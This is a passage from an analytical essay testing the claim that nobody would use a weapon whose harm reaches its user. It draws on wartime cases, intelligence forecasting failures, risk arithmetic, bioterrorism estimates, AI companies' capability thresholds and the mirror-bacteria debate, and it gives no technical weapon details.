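These people had practical motives, not fanatical ones. A pest was eating their grass or trees, a disease would kill it and spare everything they cared about, and some of them released the disease without waiting for permission. Armand-Delille didn't need anyone's help to start an epidemic across much of a continent. His case also shows that a weapon can be highly selective and still escape its user's control. The myxoma virus mostly spared other species, as he expected, but it killed rabbits in countries he had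 never meant to affect.

This is only loosely a natural experiment, because we can't observe the same farmers deciding whether to spread a disease that would also kill their sheep. We can be fairly sure they wouldn't have, but only because killing their sheep would have defeated the purpose.

Farmers already shot and poisoned rabbits, and their neighbours thanked them for it. They had no moral objection to killing rabbits, so a weapon that wouldn't harm them removed their last objection. Almost everyone has a very strong moral objection to killing people, and would still have it if the weapon were perfectly safe for the user. The rabbit cases therefore can't show how many people would use a selective weapon against other people. They are better evidence that a government's refusal may not hold people back for long once they want a result and feel safe.

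### Choosing a safer weapon

None of these cases offers good evidence that blowback alone stopped a government from using a weapon it otherwise wanted to use. The clearest effect was a delay before the attack at Ypres, when the Germans waited two weeks for the right wind, moved 6,000 cylinders to another part of the line, and then postponed the attack twice more. They waited partly because the gas had to reach the French, not only to protect their own troops.

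The evidence that blowback affects which weapons governments choose and how they use them is better but uneven. Japan's search for a safer weapon after Zhejiang and the move to underground nuclear tests are strong cases. Gas shells and the American stockpile are weaker cases, because the safer weapon was also more useful. Soviet smallpox is a partial exception, since the Soviet Union prepared a contagious weapon that it could deliver only to places on its own continent.

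Blowback seems to influence the choice of weapons more reliably than it prevents their use, but only a handful of cases support this, and they may be a misleading sample. Historians are more likely to learn of an attack that left thousands of the attacker's own soldiers with cholera than of a weapon that an official rejected because it would kill his own side, since that decision may have left only a memo in a closed archive, or no record at all.

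The distinction also does not hold for the most destructive weapons. A government put off by a weapon's blowback can usually use a safer version. A weapon that would kill most of humanity whatever its user did has no safer version, so choosing another weapon means never using that one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, list eleven countries that had biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and count 18 occasions between 1915 and 2000 on which states used or may have used such weapons. They found no evidence that any of these programmes tried to develop a weapon that could threaten humanity's existence.

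That is what we would expect if governments avoid weapons that would destroy them, and it is the best historical support for "nobody would use it". But it only concerns governments, and as far as anyone knows, none of them could have built such a weapon even if they had wanted to. In every case of use described here, the people who decided to use the weapon could expect most of their own side to survive.

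## Whether "that would be stupid" predicts what others will do

The generals at Loos and in Zhejiang presumably didn't think they were being stupid. Someone who calls an act stupid is weighing its benefits and drawbacks as they see them, so their judgement predicts what another person will do only if that person sees them in much the same way. We constantly assume that other people do, and we're usually right. Drivers, for example, rely on this assumption when they expect that nobody coming the other way wants a head-on collision. But intelligence agencies have learned to distrust it when predicting what foreign governments will do.

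### Mirror-imaging

Intelligence analysts call this assumption mirror-imaging. A standard warning against it is in Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts. In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, Heuer describes mirror-imaging as filling a gap in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will do what one's own country would do in its place. An analyst does this when they begin a sentence with "if I were running the Indian Government".

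Heuer's example from 1977 is very close to "nobody would use it". American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, tended to dismiss the evidence because "there is no enemy they could effectively use it on". South Africa went on to build six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them all without using any, so the analysts may have been right that it had no good target. But in 1993 its president, F. W. de Klerk, explained that the government had planned to reveal the weapons in a crisis to persuade the United States and other powers to step in. The analysts had considered how useful the weapon would be in a war but not that it might be useful as a threat.

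People who imagine themselves in someone else's place can be wrong about what that person wants, what they believe, or how carefully they decide. "Nobody would use it" is open to all three errors. Premise 3, that everyone would care enough to refrain, is about what people want. Premise 2, that everyone would know the harm would reach them, is about what people believe. Both premises also depend on people deciding carefully enough to act on what they know and want. Someone who knows that a weapon is dangerous and wants to live may still use it in a rage, or because subordinates were afraid to pass on bad news.

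Heuer accepts that an analyst with no insight into another government's thinking may have nothing better to go on than mirror-imaging, but says the analyst shouldn't put much confidence in the result.

### Missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its shipments of military supplies to Cuba. On 19 September the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), an estimate which concluded that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack.

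The estimate also considered whether the Soviet Union might put medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles on the island. It acknowledged that they would bring "considerable military advantage", but judged a submarine base more likely and said that either step would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". It added that Soviet leaders "evidently" recognized that an offensive base might provoke the United States to intervene, which would defeat the build-up's purpose of protecting Cuba. They would be risking the loss of the island and possibly a nuclear war.

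Soviet leaders had decided to send the missiles months earlier. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. Two weeks later, after the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, admitted two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that "we came down on the wrong side", but he defended the reasoning. The analysts had very little direct evidence. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports from observers in Cuba that could be connected with offensive weapons. Kent thought that two or three of these should have made the analysts stop and think, but none had arrived by 19 September. So the analysts relied on what they knew of Soviet behaviour. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how strongly Americans felt about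 Cuba, so the analysts found it hard to believe that they would run such a risk there "of all places".

Some critics said that the analysts should have tried to see the world through Soviet eyes. This advice infuriated Kent, because his experts on the Soviet Union always tried to reason like its leaders and had done so this time. He compared the advice to telling pastry cooks that flour is useful. He also scorned one intelligence service's imitation Kremlin, staffed partly by former Communists, which produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" that no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

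Kent explained the error by saying that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." The analysts had inferred that the Soviet Union was unlikely to send missiles because sending them would be a mistake. That inference depends on the assumption that Soviet leaders don't make mistakes of that size, and Kent's defence concedes that they do. Kent also said that when an opponent's move looks suicidal and there is no hard evidence that it is coming, an analyst "will probably misestimate him every time", and "nobody would use it" is a prediction about this kind of move.

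Kent took some comfort from having been right about how the United States would react, and wrote that this vindicated the estimate in a way. But the analysts had been asked what Khrushchev would do.

In fairness to Kent, the estimate called the missiles unlikely, not impossible. He also said that similar errors were bound to happen again whenever analysts had so little to go on.

Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, found a more specific fault. The analysts imagined a Soviet leader who was, in effect, "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" and understood American public opinion, and nobody seems to have checked whether Khrushchev did. Khrushchev feared that the United States would invade Cuba, and calculated that it wouldn't dare once the missiles were ready to fire. The estimate was right that his main goal was to protect Castro, but wrong about what he believed would achieve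 it. In 1964, Kent still suggested that Khrushchev had thought American resolve was weakening, but according to Smith, Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive.

Sending missiles to Cuba may not even have been a mistake. Khrushchev risked nuclear war and had to make a humiliating public retreat. But President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Castro's government outlived the Soviet Union. Either Khrushchev made an enormous blunder, as leaders sometimes do, or the move made some sense in Moscow even though it looked senseless in Washington. In both cases, Washington's opinion of the move was a poor guide to his decision.

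Kent thought that foreign leaders were usually fairly easy to predict because they are in their right minds, have to discuss big decisions with advisers, know their country's interests and traditions, and are well informed. Most governments meet most of these conditions most of the time. But the leader of an apocalyptic sect might meet none of them, and Guy Bartkus, who bombed the fertility clinic in Palm Springs, had no advisers to talk him out of it. Kent was wrong about the Kremlin, and if his reasons are the right ones, predictions of restraint should be much less reliable for people like these than for Soviet leaders.

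### Pearl Harbor, India and Ukraine

In 1941 American officials believed that Japan would do anything to avoid war because its leaders knew that the United States was stronger. Many Japanese leaders did know this, and doubted that they could win a long war. But the United States had cut off their oil, and they preferred a desperate gamble on war to giving up their conquests in China. The American officials had underestimated how much Japan's leaders were willing to risk.

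Heuer cites a study by Abraham Ben-Zvi of five surprise attacks that intelligence agencies failed to foresee. In each case, reports of preparations for an attack conflicted with a general assumption about what the enemy would do, and the agencies trusted the assumption over the reports. This is a more serious problem than an occasional wrong guess, because people who are sure that an attack would be stupid also have a reason to explain away the evidence that one is coming.

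India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised the United States, although the new ruling party had promised during its campaign to make India a nuclear power. American officials assumed that it would back down for fear of economic sanctions. They were right that sanctions would follow, but India's government wanted the bomb more than it feared them. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure to foresee the tests for the CIA, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". India had also hidden its preparations well, so bad reasoning was only part of the problem.

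Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many specialists argued that it was unlikely because it would do Russia far too much harm. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), who had also thought an invasion unlikely, examined these forecasts in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*. The specialists had expected hard fighting, heavy sanctions and isolation, and were right that the invasion would harm Russia enormously. But they had missed that Russia's government had been growing more willing to take risks since the mid-2000s, and that it was far too confident about how the invasion would go, partly because officials told Vladimir Putin what they thought he wanted to hear. Russia even left large reserves in Western institutions, where Western governments promptly froze them. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that no one could have predicted such sanctions,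 although many people had predicted them.

Ivan Timofeev, one of the Russian experts who had argued that an invasion made no sense, later offered nearly the same defence as Kent. He wrote in *Why experts believed an armed conflict with Ukraine would never happen* (The Moscow Times, 2022) that the experts had been wrong about the decision but right about its consequences.

Many people did expect Russia to invade Ukraine in 2022. A former vice-president of Germany's foreign intelligence service says in Ukrinform's *All Western intelligence agencies underestimate Ukrainian resistance* that the vast majority of European agencies did not expect a full-scale invasion, but American and British intelligence did. Much of the public in seven EU countries also expected an invasion, according to a survey reported in Euronews' *Majorities across EU think Russia will invade Ukraine this year* (2022). For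 *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022) polled international relations scholars in the United States in the weeks before the invasion. Fifty-six per cent thought that Russia would use new military force against Ukraine within a year, which was easier to predict than a march on Kyiv, and only 20 per cent thought it wouldn't. In an earlier poll of 905 scholars, taken just before Russia seized Crimea in 2014, only 14 per cent had expected Russian forces to intervene, according to Good Authority's *Who predicted Russia's military intervention*. The share may have been higher in 2022 because scholars had learned from Crimea, or because the army gathering at the border was hard to overlook.

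### Forecasts that nobody remembers

These cases show that predictions of restraint can fail, but not how often they do. Failed predictions get more attention than correct ones. Historians have written many books about Pearl Harbor, but governments don't hold inquiries into attacks that never happened. Few people could name any of the "hundreds" of cases in which Kent claimed his office's estimates had been correct. Every year since 1945, anyone who predicted that no country would use a nuclear weapon in the following year has been right.

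Hendrix and colleagues' poll, for example, asked half of the scholars about Russia and the other half about China. Of those who answered the question about China, 69 per cent thought that it would not use military force against Taiwan in the next year. They were right, but nobody has written an article about why.

Hindsight also makes the failures look worse. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* warns that critics who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how well they would have done in the analysts' place.

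Finding an error rate requires scoring a large number of forecasts, including the dull ones. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored more than 1,500 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made over about six years. The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what wouldn't, and their forecasts were well calibrated, which means that events they gave a 10 per cent chance happened about 10 per cent of the time. Some of these were forecasts of restraint. In Policy Options, Mandel quotes the forecast that it was "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

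A larger follow-up, Mandel and Barnes's *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), examined 3,622 forecasts and again found very good calibration. If anything, the analysts were underconfident. The study found no evidence that they did well mainly because their questions were easy.

Other studies give less reason to trust expert predictions. Wicken and Beadle (2024), in *Norske eksperters prediksjoner om krigen i Ukraina*, scored 173 predictions about Ukraine by the ten experts whom the Norwegian media quoted most. The experts were right 81 per cent of the time, but someone who always predicted "no change" would have been right 80 per cent of the time. They were right only 48 per cent of the time on whether Russia would launch a full-scale invasion and how it would unfold. The experts who missed the invasion were about as accurate on other questions as those who had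 foreseen it, so they weren't simply bad forecasters. Wicken and Beadle also describe Philip Tetlock's study of 284 American experts, who struggled to beat random guessing.

The Norwegian result shows why a high score can be misleading. Suppose a hundred countries mass troops on a border and five of them attack. Someone who says every time that an attack would be stupid and so won't happen is right in 95 cases but gives no warning of the five wars.

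These studies are stronger evidence for the graded version of "nobody would use it" than the famous surprises are against it. Governments usually refrain from acts that would badly harm them, and forecasters who predict this are usually right. But the scores cover many kinds of forecasts, so they don't show how often the inference from "that would be stupid" to "they won't do it" is wrong.

They also aren't much help with very small probabilities. In the forecast that Mandel quotes, "very unlikely" meant one chance in ten. That is useful to know about a border war, but one chance in ten of a plague that kills billions would be terrifying. For a weapon like that, it matters whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. If forecasters considered two thousand possible events, about two would happen if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, and almost certainly none would if each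 had a one-in-a-million chance. The two results could look the same by luck, so even an excellent record on ordinary questions doesn't show that anyone can estimate a chance that small.

### Capabilities before intentions

Military planners traditionally judge what an adversary can do before they judge what it intends, much as AI companies tie some of their safeguards to what a model can do. Intentions are hidden, and a leader can change them overnight, while an arsenal usually takes years to build. In early 2022, German and American officials agreed that Russia had everything in place for an invasion but disagreed about whether it would invade.

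Sometimes people have not yet formed an intention that others could discover. Kent suggested asking people what they plan to do with next year's holiday, writing down the answer, and asking them again in a year. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten made the same point about Ukraine. Putin might have massed his troops without having decided whether to invade, in which case no spy could have found out what he would decide. Ukraine would still have had to prepare for the troops.

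Capabilities aren't always easy to judge either. Kent mentions that his colleagues had recently raised their count of one type of Soviet bomber by about 15 per cent. But they could photograph bombers, and that error is small compared with predicting no missiles in Cuba and then finding dozens.

Planners who consider only capabilities will exaggerate threats. Britain's nuclear submarines could destroy most large American cities, and nobody in Washington worries about it. In Singer's formula, ignoring intent means setting it at its maximum for everyone, which is at least as unrealistic as setting it at zero. Kent warned against "worst case" estimates, in which analysts list everything an adversary could do and assume that it may do all of it. This protects the analysts from blame, but policymakers either stop listening or get frightened and make a drastically wrong decision.

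The rule can also feed arms races, because each side sees what the other could do with its weapons and builds more of its own. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had no more than about 25, but the United States was already building a far larger force and continued. Khrushchev was then far behind, and medium-range missiles in Cuba offered a cheap way to catch up. Smith considers this a secondary motive, but the mistaken American fear probably still contributed to the decision to put missiles in Cuba.

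Mirror-imaging can also lead analysts to exaggerate a threat. Before the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, many analysts thought Saddam Hussein must be hiding chemical or biological weapons, since it would be stupid to endure years of sanctions to protect weapons he didn't have. He had none, but he seems to have wanted Iran to think he might.

The harm from exaggerating a threat depends on how a government responds. A government that builds a weapon to counter a possible one gives its neighbours a new capability to worry about. Stockpiling vaccines or masks threatens nobody, and if the attack never comes, the government has mostly wasted money. Research on defences falls in between, because from outside a closed laboratory it can look a lot like research on weapons.

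## How a rare motive enters a risk estimate

Nearly everyone who has studied the subject agrees that very few people would use a weapon likely to kill them too. They disagree about how reassuring this is. "Very few" is a proportion, and the danger also depends on how many people have the weapon.

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, compares two imaginary worlds. In the first, almost every citizen has access to weapons that could destroy the world, but all the citizens are peaceful. In the second, only a quarter of the population has access to a single such weapon, but the people are psychopaths. Someone who counted only the weapons would choose the second world. The example is a good argument for studying motives, but it makes everyone in each world alike. In the real world, nearly everybody is peaceful and nobody knows how many people are not, so the number of people with access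 matters a great deal.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that *N* people are able to carry out an attack, and that each has a chance *p* of attempting one in a given year. Each person's chance of not attempting one is 1 − *p*. If they all decide independently, the chance that none of them attempts an attack is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. So:

Chance of at least one attempt = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

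When *p* is very small, this is almost exactly:

Chance of at least one attempt ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

Here e is about 2.718, and *Np* is the average number of attempts per year. Over a longer period, the average is *Np* times the number of years. While *Np* is far below 1, the chance of an attempt is nearly the same as *Np*, so doubling either *N* or *p* nearly doubles that chance. When *Np* is 1, the chance is 63 per cent rather than 100, because some years would have two or three attempts and others none.

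The cases below use invented inputs, including the assumption in the last column that one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

| Case | Able people | Chance per person per year | Period | At least one attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few able people, harm reaches the user | 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 years | 1% | 0.01% |
| Easier access | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 year | 63% | 1% |
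| Harm can be aimed | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 years | 63% | 1% |

In every row, it is true that almost nobody would use the weapon. Easier access gives a thousand times as many people the capability, without making any of them more willing to use it. If the harm can be aimed, the number of people with the capability stays the same, but each is a hundred times more likely to use it because, as in the payoff example, the user expects to escape most of the harm. The true increase might be tenfold or ten-thousandfold. With both changes, we should expect about a hundred attempts a year, and one success.

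Multiplying *Np* by the chance that an attempt works allows for failure. That chance depends on whom *N* counts. Attempts should succeed fairly often if *N* includes only people who already have the skill and equipment, but most will fail if it includes everyone with a biology degree. An analyst who counts only the skilled and equipped, and then also assumes that most of their attempts fail for lack of skill or equipment, will underestimate the risk.

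### Accidents need no motive

Torres uses the same arithmetic for accidents. In the example, 500 people in a world of 10 billion each have a button that would destroy civilization. None wants to press it, but each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. Torres puts the chance that civilization collapses within a decade at 99 per cent, which is correct, since 1 − 0.99^500 is 99.3 per cent.

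In a longer version of the argument, *Error and Terror*, Torres imagines that all 10 billion people have a doomsday app on their phones and that each has a 0.000001 per cent chance of setting it off by mistake. About a hundred people would then set it off accidentally, so the world would have practically no chance of surviving. Torres quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's warning about "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine".

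One reader objected, fairly, that each person's chance of a mistake could be lower. If each of the 500 people had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake per decade, the chance of disaster would fall from 99 per cent to about 5 per cent.

Torres thinks error could be a bigger threat than terror, because everyone with the technology to destroy the world could do it by accident, including people who would never do it on purpose. But a button is unusually easy to press by mistake. Someone who has never worked with a dangerous virus can't let one escape, so for laboratory accidents *N* is the number of people who do that work, whatever their intentions, and it may be small.

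### An estimate of the motive

Few researchers have tried to put realistic numbers into this calculation. Righetti (2025) tries in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The report estimates the risk that one to five people, acting for no state or organization, will cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It multiplies the number of people with a suitable education and enough money by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could also avoid being stopped, the rate at which such people would try, and the chance that the disease would spread.

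Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people worldwide could do it, with a 90 per cent range from 23,000 to 405,000. This is also a guess, and Olvera's two experts disagreed a hundredfold on a similar number for the United States. Righetti puts the chance that at least one of these people tries at about 1 per cent a year, and the chance of an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year. Such an epidemic might kill about 2.5 million people. Multiplying those last two figures gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti's simulations, which vary the inputs within their ranges, give about 2,000. A 1 per cent chance shared among 89,000 people is roughly one in 9 million per person, so the table's figure of one in 10 million is close to a serious estimate.

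Righetti counts someone as motivated only if they would spend at least a month of the year trying to turn a virus into a weapon. Nobody has data on this, so the report compares several indirect methods. One is to search past plots for people who might have chosen an epidemic if they could. There were about two in thirty years, which gives 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year. Assuming instead that attempts are about as common as publicly known plots against American presidents gives 0.1 per million. A third method multiplies the number of people with extreme beliefs by the share of extremists who turn violent, and its lowest result is 0.00002.

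Righetti also surveyed 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Their answers for science graduates ranged from below 0.01 to 100 per million. Righetti suspects some misread the question, and gives the survey less weight than the comparisons with past violence. More research would probably help less with motive than with the other factors, though governments may have secret information that would narrow the estimate.

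Some of Righetti's evidence concerns harm to the user's own side. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists toward weapons that don't spread from person to person, perhaps partly because a contagious disease would also have killed people they cared about. A loner has fewer people to care about. So the harm described in premise 1 may deter groups more than individuals, which matters if technology is making individuals more capable.

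### Whether the able are the willing

The *p* in the formula is the rate among people who are able to attack, which may differ from the rate among everyone else. Amodei thinks it is lower. He starts from a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wrote in 2000 that new technologies would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Amodei suggests that ability and motive are negatively correlated because experts have more to lose, and that AI could break this link.

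If he is right, AI would raise both *N* and *p*. Suppose that 10,000 experts each have a one-in-10-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and that AI makes another million people capable of one, each with a one-in-a-million chance of attempting it. The number of capable people rises about a hundredfold, but the expected number of attempts rises about a thousandfold, from one every thousand years to one a year.

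Righetti assumes the opposite. The report gives people with doctorates in laboratory biology a rate of 0.3 attempts per million per year, science graduates 0.03, and everyone else 0.01. Experts are more likely to think of such an attack and to consider it worth trying. A three-month project with a 20 per cent chance of working is more tempting than a year-long one with a 1 per cent chance. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters in 2001, was an anthrax researcher.

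Under Righetti's assumptions, most of the people AI would newly enable belong to the groups least likely to try. Righetti considers an AI system that enables an extra tenth of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps them plan. The number of able people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to about 1 per cent a year. Part of that increase comes from Righetti's assumption that people without doctorates would try twice as often because they would have a better chance of succeeding. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave a median estimate of 0.6 per cent.

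Amodei and Righetti may disagree less than it seems. Amodei describes who wants to kill a great many people, while Righetti estimates who would try to do it with a virus. A disturbed person with no training might want to kill many people more than any biologist does, but still use a gun. Neither Amodei nor Righetti has data on the important question of how many of these people would switch to a virus if using one became easy.

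AI may be helping trained people more than novices. Richard Moulange, a biosecurity specialist then at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in January 2026 that most studies had found little evidence that AI meaningfully helps novices, but increasing evidence that it helps people with doctorates. If that still holds, AI is mostly making trained biologists more dangerous. This is good news if Amodei is right about who has the motive, but bad news if Righetti is. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent, counting every kind of attacker.

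### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The one-in-10-million chance, *p*, is an average across everyone, including the majority who would never attempt anything like this. If one person in 10,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year and the rest have none, the average is one in 10 million, and the danger is the same as if everyone had that chance.

The objection has more force over longer periods, because the formula treats every year as a fresh draw. If instead one person in 100,000 is permanently disposed to attack and nobody else ever would, a group of 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person, and waiting ten years doesn't raise that chance to 63 per cent, as the formula would. The true risk is probably between these two estimates, since people change, as Ćirković argues, and new people become able to attack every year.

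People also influence one another. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and that heavy news coverage of a new virus might inspire several attempts at once. If copycats caused attempts to come in batches of five, an average of one attempt a year would mean one batch every five years on average. The chance of an attempt in any given year would then be 18 per cent instead of 63, though a year with one attempt would probably have five. The trigger for such a wave is hard to predict. COVID-19, for example, does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

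The longer an attack takes to prepare, the more people are likely to give up. Righetti estimates that, of those willing to spend a month on an attack, about a third would keep going for three months and only 8 per cent for a year. The specialists and forecasters surveyed put the one-year figure at about 5 per cent. Technology that shortened the work would therefore increase the number of serious attempts even if no more people started.

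Needing a willing helper reduces the risk far more. Ten thousand people form about 50 million possible pairs. If each person has a one-in-10-million chance of being willing in a given year, independently of everyone else, the chance that both people in at least one pair are willing is about one in 2 million, compared with one in a thousand when a single attacker is enough. In practice, people with the same unusual beliefs find each other online, and a helper may not know what the project is for, so the real reduction would be smaller, though still large. Anything that could replace the helper, including an AI model, would remove that reduction.

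The worst problem is that guessing a tiny probability can seem to justify anything. Suppose someone says they can't rule out a one-in-a-million chance per year of a plague that kills all eight billion of us. That makes 8,000 expected deaths a year, four times Righetti's estimate, without any evidence. Anyone could do the same for any catastrophe they can imagine. A guess like this deserves little weight unless some observation could show that it is too high.

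### What a record of no attacks can rule out

A period without any events can sometimes put an upper limit on their likely rate. If events happen at a steady average rate, and we would expect three over some period, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. So when nothing has happened in *n* years, the rate is unlikely to be above 3/*n* a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

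Eighty-one years without nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk is low. It suggests that the average chance was below 3/81, or 3.7 per cent a year. An annual chance that high would amount to 31 per cent over a decade, so on this evidence alone the next ten years could be very dangerous.

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic. Suppose that Righetti's 89,000 people have all been able to cause one for ten years, which makes 890,000 person-years. The rule then limits the rate of epidemics to about 3.4 per million person-years. Righetti thinks only one in five attempts by these people would cause an epidemic, so there could be as many as 17 attempts per million person-years. That limit is more than fifty times the highest rate Righetti assumes for any group. It is also above the rate of one in 100,000 from the case where the harm can be aimed, so the absence of epidemics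 can't rule out that rate either.

A record of failed attempts would give a tighter limit, but the public record is incomplete. It contains only about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years, yet some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use the poison.

The rule also gives no lower limit, since the record would be just as empty if no one had the motive. And it applies only to the conditions people faced while that record accumulated. If nearly everyone able to start an epidemic has so far expected to suffer from it, their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do with a weapon that spared them.

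### People who react to the estimate

Engineers developed this kind of risk analysis for machines, and some critics think it is the wrong tool for terrorism. Unlike a failing valve, a terrorist may choose a weapon after studying the defences, so the chance of an attack depends partly on what the defenders do, and even on what they publish. If a government announced that one kind of attack was very unlikely and stopped guarding against it, attackers would have more reason to choose it. Righetti mentions a long debate about this, including a 2008 report by the US National Academies on DHS's bioterrorism assessments and a 2011 paper by Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox.

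The critics are right that *p* isn't fixed. A defence that halves the chance of success with one weapon won't halve the danger if attackers switch to another. This matters most for governments and organized groups, and less for a despairing loner who may never look into anyone's defences. But it doesn't support the claim that nobody would use the weapon, because an adversary who adapts will also notice when a weapon becomes easier to make or safer to use.

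Righetti accepts that such estimates have inherent limits and offers this one to complement specialists' judgement. The model is simple enough for readers to replace any of the numbers with their own.

### What AI companies measure

AI companies decide which safeguards a model needs mainly by testing what it can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets one threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophe. Another covers models that could stand in for the world's few leading specialists on a well-funded team developing a new weapon, and neither threshold depends on how many people want to make or use such weapons.

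OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also uses capability thresholds. OpenAI describes its purpose as "identifying progress in capability" and planning how to respond. A model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that this could mean helping 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Righetti counts about 20 million science graduates with enough money to try, so 0.01 per cent would be 2,000 people. If each had a one-in-10-million chance of making an attempt in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be 0.02 per cent with 2,000 people and 86 per cent with 20 million.

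Motive enters a risk estimate less directly. One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a danger is plausibility, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and the company also considers how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that users "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. That likelihood depends on what users want as well as on what the model can do.

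Anthropic addresses motive more openly in its February 2026 risk report. It acknowledges that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare and caused limited casualties, but judges the expected harm from a biological attack to be substantial "even if the overall rate of attempts is relatively small". It cites Righetti's estimate and admits it is uncertain about the characteristics and skills of potential attackers.

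Basing the thresholds on capability is sensible because a company can test its own model but can't test everyone who might misuse it. But a capability threshold isn't enough to work out how much a safeguard is worth, which also requires an estimate of how many people would try to misuse the model. Righetti's estimate implies that the imagined AI system would cause 12,000 extra expected deaths a year if nobody took precautions, a loss of about $100 billion, which is enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If the true motive rate were a hundred times lower, the loss would also be a hundred times lower.

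Companies do see some evidence of motive, because people who want a model's help have to ask for it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse of its models, including for biological purposes, between December 2025 and August 2026. But asking a chatbot a question takes a few seconds, so the number of people who ask is a poor guide to how many would spend months on an attack.

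A mistake at Anthropic shows how much can depend on a motive that nobody has measured. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models, and many of the firms that vetted them couldn't have screened out even unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk after disclosing the gap, but not above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

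The gap changed who had access to the unfiltered models without changing what anyone wanted. Suppose, pessimistically, that access alone made all 50,000 contractors able to carry out an attack. If each had a one-in-10-million chance per year of attempting one, the chance of at least one attempt during those eleven months was about 0.5 per cent. At one in 100,000 per year, it was 37 per cent.

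## Two present cases: mirror bacteria and advanced AI

Scientists and governments are debating both mirror bacteria and advanced AI in 2026. "Nobody would use it" is most convincing for mirror bacteria, which might harm everyone on Earth, including whoever released them, and much other life. Someone who uses advanced AI to rob a company or take over a country expects to benefit while other people suffer, so the argument is least convincing there.

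### What the scientists concluded about mirror bacteria

Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who calls pandemic agents useless to states, began reading about mirror life after Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, started funding his biosecurity research in 2019. Ornes describes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* how Esvelt came to fear that mirror organisms could cause unstoppable infections if they escaped from a laboratory, and that someone could turn them into weapons. In February 2022 he explained his fears over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake, but Relman was troubled instead.

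Both were among the 38 scientists who published the warning in *Science* in December 2024, together with a long technical report. Adamala and colleagues said they could not rule out the worst case of lethal infections across much of the living world. Medicines and other countermeasures might give some local protection, but nobody could deploy them widely enough to protect whole ecosystems. Even a mirror bacterium that infected far fewer species could do irreversible harm.

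If the worst forecast is right, premise 1, that the harm would reach the user, is about as close to true as it could be. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says low- and middle-income countries could suffer disproportionately, but a rich country with excellent hospitals also needs crops and livestock, so its government could hardly expect to escape harm.

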